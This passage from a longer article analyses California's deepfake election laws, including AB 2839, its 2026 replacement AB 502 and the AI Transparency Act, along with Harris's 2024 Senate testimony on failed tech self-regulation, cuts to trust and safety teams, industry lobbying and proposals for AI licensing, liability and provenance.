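The legislature later narrowed AB 2839 through AB 502, a bill by Gail Pellerin and Berman that replaced the text Mendez had struck down. Newsom signed it on 19 September 2026, and it took effect immediately so that it would apply to the November election. GovBuddy's *AB 502* (2026) gives the new text.

| | AB 2839 (2024) | AB 502 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Start of ban | 120 days before an election | 30 days before |
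| End of ban for elections officials and voting equipment | 60 days after | 38 days after |
| Test for content about candidates | Reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or prospects | Material to voters' decisions or to confidence in the election |
| Satire | Legal only with a label | Legal with a label, or if a reasonable person would recognise it as satire |
| Label on a video | As large as the largest other text | At least 4 per cent of the display's height or width, whichever is less |
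| Who can sue | Anyone who saw or heard it, candidates, committees, elections officials | The person depicted, candidates, committees, elections officials |

These changes meet several of Mendez's objections and show that the 2024 law could have been much narrower. But AB 502 still restricts political speech based on its content, and it keeps the old definition of malice, so someone who reposts a deepfake to expose it may still be at risk. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the First Amendment Coalition opposed the bill. The Senate committee that analysed it in July 2025 had received no letters of support in time, even from CITED. Harris probably testified on AB 502 that year, since the record of his appearances includes a hearing on a bill with the same subject.

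Two less ambitious laws fared better. Newsom extended the 2019 law until 2031 on the day he signed AB 502, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs new laws to protect California elections from Trump interference* (2026). He had also signed AB 2355 in 2024 with CITED's bills, though it was not part of CITED's package. AB 2355 requires political committees to disclose when their advertisements use AI-generated or substantially altered content. It stayed in force after the October 2024 injunction, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024).

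### Provenance laws

AB 3211 would have required AI companies to put watermarks containing provenance data into the content their systems generated, and large platforms to show that data to users. By July 2024 the bill had reached the Senate Appropriations Committee, but it never became law.

CITED tried again the following year with the California AI Transparency Act of 2025, which Newsom signed. Buffy Wicks, who had carried AB 3211, carried this bill too. The act requires large social networks, search engines and messaging services to identify AI-generated content, and makers of phones and cameras to let people add provenance data to their photos and videos. Harris helped make the public case for the law, writing with Liebert that it would give people "critically important tools" for judging what is authentic.

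This approach avoids much of the trouble with the deepfake bills. A platform can report that AI made a video without deciding whether the video is false, malicious or funny, and nobody has to take it down. But this only works if the video carries provenance data, and someone who faked the mayoral candidate's bribe with an open-weight model could use a version that doesn't add any.

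## Harris's Senate testimony on self-regulation and lobbying

On 17 September 2024, the day Newsom signed the two deepfake bills, Harris testified to the US Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley was its senior Republican. The hearing was the subcommittee's sixth on AI in that Congress, according to Blumenthal's office (*Blumenthal and Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*). *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) studied the subcommittee's hearings from 2023 and 2024 and found that participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry".

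Like the executives who had testified earlier, Harris and the three other witnesses had industry backgrounds, but they came as critics. Hawley said they lacked "quite the vested interest" of those executives. Harris had a different interest, since he advised CITED, which was sponsoring bills that technology trade groups opposed.

Harris testified that voluntary self-regulation does not work, that the senators' own proposals already contained many of the solutions, and that it was not too late to act.

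### TikTok and the bear

Harris's main example of failed self-regulation was Facebook. He said that in 2018 the company tried to make time on its platforms "time well spent" by showing people fewer viral videos and more posts from friends and family. TikTok took over the market for viral videos, and Facebook and Instagram were by then trying to win it back with Reels, a similar format. Harris concluded that when one company tries to be responsible, a less responsible one "steps in to fill the void".

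This is a collective action problem. Every company might prefer a market with fewer viral videos, but none wants to be the only one to give them up. A law can solve this by binding all competitors at once.

The example is weak evidence, though. Harris gave the senators no figures for Facebook's losses from the change, and TikTok might have grown just as fast without it. Viral videos are also a difficult subject for legislation, because a law requiring every platform to show fewer of them would probably violate the First Amendment.

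He also told the senators a story that he said people used in at least two of the biggest technology companies. In the story, regulators are a bear chasing the companies, and the bear eats the slowest runner. By that logic, a company is safe as long as it can point to another that is doing worse on safety, and anything it spends beyond that is wasted.

The bear story is industry talk, and Harris did not link it to any particular decision. But Blumenthal responded that "all of the tech companies" were following this strategy, which was more than Harris had said. The story is more useful for explaining why a law might work where promises do not, since a company cannot excuse itself by pointing to a worse competitor if the law sets a fixed standard.

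Later events suggest that advertisers and investors do not reliably punish companies for cutting back on safety. Twitter's revenue fell after Elon Musk bought the company and slashed its safety teams, but according to Tech Policy Press' *A Realist Perspective on Trust & Safety*, some advertisers later seemed to be returning to the platform, now X. Meta's loosening of its hate speech rules in January 2025 apparently did not deter investors, since its share price then reached a record high, although share prices rise for many reasons.

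### The cuts to safety teams

Harris said that trust and safety teams, which write and enforce a platform's rules on harmful content, had "shrunk dramatically" in two years. When Blumenthal asked whether this was true of every company, Harris cited Benavidez's report *Big Tech Backslide*. The transcript credits the report to "The Free Press", but the advocacy group Free Press published it.

Free Press (2023) found that Meta, Twitter and YouTube had dropped 17 policies against hate and disinformation and laid off more than 40,000 employees and contractors. The Shorenstein Center's *Information quality may decrease as companies cut back on trust and safety* gives the period for these changes as November 2022 to November 2023.

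The 40,000 figure covers layoffs of every kind, and in announcing the report Free Press said only that "many" were in trust and safety. Harris's other figure, the 81 per cent of Twitter's staff whom Musk had reportedly let go, is not limited to trust and safety either. The policy changes are more direct evidence. The Shorenstein Center's list of them includes X beginning to allow political advertisements and Meta relaxing its transparency and labelling rules for them.

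The report also concerned social media platforms, while the hearing was about AI. William Saunders gave a more relevant example when he said that OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, no longer existed. Several of its members had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed.

Harris had first-hand knowledge of the two Meta teams he said had disappeared, civic integrity and responsible AI. But a company can close a team and move its work elsewhere. The day after Harris testified, in a statement to the Senate Intelligence Committee that was not a reply to him, Meta (2024) said that around 40,000 people worked on its "overall safety and security" and that it had invested more than $20 billion in the area.

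A total like that is a poor measure of priorities. Brian Boland, a former Facebook vice president, told senators in 2022 to look at where a company assigns its engineers, because they are its scarcest staff (*Testimony of Brian Thomas Boland*). In his experience, Facebook's safety teams were "often under-resourced".

Harris acknowledged one exception to the trend, which he told Blumenthal he would not like: TikTok had been hiring many of the people other companies had let go. This contrasts with his first example, in which TikTok was the less responsible competitor. The exception did not last. Four weeks after the hearing, Fortune published *TikTok layoffs favor AI content moderation* (2024). EMARKETER later reported further cuts as part of a global restructuring, and TikTok said automation already handled more than 85 per cent of its takedowns.

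Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* described rolling layoffs at Meta, Google, Microsoft and other companies in the two years after 2023. Harris was therefore right about the direction of the industry, even though his figures did not measure the cuts to safety teams.

### Getting credit for harm that never happened

Blumenthal asked whether companies reward employees for safety work. Harris recalled that soon after he joined Facebook's civic integrity team, a friend of a friend told him they avoided such teams because "you can never show impact". If the work succeeds, nothing happens, and there is nothing to write in a performance review. Harris said he had heard versions of this across the industry, and had heard of people being asked to prove they had reduced the number of public relations emergencies.

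Margaret Mitchell, who had worked at Google and Microsoft, gave the senators a similar account. She added that people who work on safety are promoted more slowly, so fewer reach the senior jobs where they could change a company's priorities.

In written answers to the Senate, Facebook (2021) had described its reviews differently. It said that it evaluated employees in a "holistic" way and that the people developing its apps had goals for safety and security as well as engagement. One of those goals concerned the prevalence of objectionable content, which a team can measure before and after a change, so some safety work produces results that an employee can show a manager. The problem Harris described is more serious for rare events, such as a foreign operation to disrupt an election, because a year without an incident might mean that the team did well or that nobody attacked.

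Jason Sattizahn, a later witness who worked at Meta from 2018 to 2024, went beyond criticizing poor incentives, alleging in *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025) that the company had responded to public pressure by "deliberately compromising" its internal processes, policies and research to protect profits.

### Promises about AI

Harris called AI companies' voluntary commitments to the White House and a voluntary accord on AI and elections "positive steps forward". But he said there had been "very little clear progress" towards keeping them.

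That was too harsh on the White House commitments. Seven companies made them in 2023, and two months after the hearing Miller (2024), in *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*, reported on what the companies had done. All except Inflection gave details, saying they were testing new systems for security flaws before release, sharing what they learned about risks and developing watermarks. Microsoft was attaching provenance data to images made with OpenAI's DALL-E 3, and Anthropic and OpenAI were letting government institutes in the US and UK test their newest models. Ben Buchanan, President Biden's AI adviser, said companies had "lived up to" their promise to publish a report on testing with each major new system.

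But most of this information came from the companies themselves, and Miller noticed that none of them mentioned an audit. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a digital rights group, had complained to the Federal Trade Commission that OpenAI no longer published any details of the data used to train its newer models.

Helen Toner offered a better argument against relying on promises, since a company can do the testing it promised and still test too little. Hawley read Sam Altman's earlier assurance that OpenAI tested its systems extensively and brought in outside experts before releasing them, and asked whether it was accurate. Toner said that it could be, but that the important questions were "how much is enough" and who decided. Saunders said that OpenAI often promised customers a release date first and then worked out how much safety testing would fit.

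Toner also described a safeguard that failed. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint board to approve releases, but according to public reports, Microsoft gave GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without the board's approval.

Harris's most specific example was the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose developers, he said, had trained it on images of child sexual abuse. He said that several companies, including Stability AI and, he believed, Hugging Face, had signed a set of "Safety by Design" principles meant to keep such material out of AI models. But he said nobody seriously tried to take the models down for about eight months after Stanford researchers reported the problem. This example is more persuasive than the TikTok story because anyone can compare what the companies promised with what they continued to host.

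Mitchell, who worked at Hugging Face, said that searching training data for such images probably breaks several laws, and she asked for the government's help. That might explain why developers fail to check their data, but not why a site would let people upload a model under the name of one that researchers had already identified.

### "Shall" and "may" in Sacramento

Harris warned the senators that a law can end up no more binding than a voluntary promise. A platform must label deepfakes if a bill says it "shall", but if the bill says "may", labeling remains optional.

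When Blumenthal asked how technology companies had behaved in California, Harris said that lobbyists asked legislators to replace "shalls" with "mays". They could make a well-meant bill meaningless "at the 11th hour". He said some lobbyists represented named companies, while others were "hiding behind industry groups". If a civil society group such as CITED proposed something too bold, it would be told that the bill could not pass unless it was weakened. This could go on for many rounds, and Harris said it was "very painful to watch".

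Harris spoke from direct experience, but he was describing his opponents, and he named no bill, company or lobbyist. The 2024 bills support only part of his account. Legislators removed the new regulator from SB 1047 in the last weeks of the session, after Anthropic asked for this, and relaxed several of AB 2655's requirements for platforms. But SB 1047 and both deepfake bills still contained binding requirements when they reached Newsom.

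Some of the narrowing was also justified. The changes to AB 2655 addressed legal problems that committee staff had found, and AB 2839 would have benefited from further narrowing, since a judge later found it too broad. SB 53 fits Harris's description better, because legislators reportedly dropped liability provisions in 2025 after industry lobbying.

### Chief executives and lobbyists

Harris gave the subcommittee quotations in which the heads of AI companies asked for regulation. He said the companies' lobbyists aimed to "kill or hobble" every AI bill. He suggested, partly as a joke, that the lobbyists were not talking to their chief executives, or were automated and running on an old operating system.

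Companies say they support regulation but object to particular bills. Senator Blumenthal, who had heard this many times, thought it was a trick and summed it up as "we're in favor of regulation, just not that regulation".

Some opponents of SB 1047 objected specifically to its focus on how companies develop models. Anthropic specified the amendments that would win its support, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said later in 2024 that mandatory safety testing of powerful systems would be necessary within about a year. Senator Amy Klobuchar told Harris during the hearing that many platforms supported her federal bill against election deepfakes. She blamed Mitch McConnell, the Senate Republican leader, for holding it up.

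The explanation is more convincing when a company can name a bill it would accept. Some trade groups told California to leave AI to Congress, but the federal law they preferred did not exist. Self-interest could also explain the contrast Harris noticed, since a large company may welcome rules that it can afford and smaller competitors cannot, but fight rules that would make it liable for harm.

Harris told the senators to take the chief executives' statements at face value, as evidence that clear rules would not hold back innovation. But Miller reported him as saying that people should treat such statements with scepticism. If the executives do not mean what they say, their statements are poor evidence about innovation, though they are still useful to a campaigner, who can quote them whenever a company opposes a bill.

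### What Harris asked Congress to do

Harris wanted Congress to enact the Blumenthal-Hawley framework, an outline for AI legislation that the two senators had published in 2023. As Blumenthal described it, companies developing high-risk AI would need a licence and have to meet transparency requirements, and an independent body with expertise in AI would oversee them. Companies would be liable when their products breached privacy, violated civil rights or caused other harm. The framework also called for rules on watermarks and on telling people when they are dealing with AI.

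Harris named liability and hard-to-remove provenance data as the two "essential components", and later added licensing and the registration of AI systems and companies. He explained these ideas most fully when questioned by John Kennedy, a Republican senator who kept asking what good they would do.

On licensing, Harris compared AI companies to doctors and lawyers, who can lose the right to practise if they break their profession's code. Kennedy asked what an AI code would contain. Harris said that systems should not harm people, discriminate or give harmful advice. These are aims more than rules. Medicine has long-established standards for judging doctors' conduct, but an AI regulator would have to develop its own before it could fairly withdraw a licence. When Kennedy asked whether this would take a new government agency, Harris mentioned an alternative proposed by the law professor Chinmayi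 Sharma, which would let people sue AI engineers for malpractice.

Kennedy also asked why existing law on injuries and contracts was not enough. Toner replied that it was unclear who should be responsible when several companies had contributed to an AI product, and that the law had not dealt well with the same problem in software security.

For provenance, Harris described three methods:

- a visible label, which is easy to understand but also easy to crop out;
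- an invisible watermark, such as a hidden pattern of pixels, which is harder to remove;
- a digital fingerprint, which identifies a file by matching it against a database.

Asked whether any company was already doing this properly, he named Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark, but said he had not tested it.

Harris thought the government would also need better staff. He asked for higher pay for technologists and much more money for the AI Safety Institute, the federal body that was starting to test advanced models. Toner agreed about the money but said that slow hiring and outdated computers drove people away too.

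He argued that there was still time for all this because many harmful uses of AI were not yet common. He expected fake voices that could talk to millions of people at once, personalised calls spreading election disinformation, and automated schemes to sexually exploit children.

The framework was not yet a bill, and Harris said he looked forward to seeing the details. Blumenthal hoped to have a text "very, very shortly". Congress already had more than 120 AI bills before it, according to *Former OpenAI, Meta, Google officials urge Congress to adopt AI safety* (2024), and none had made significant progress.
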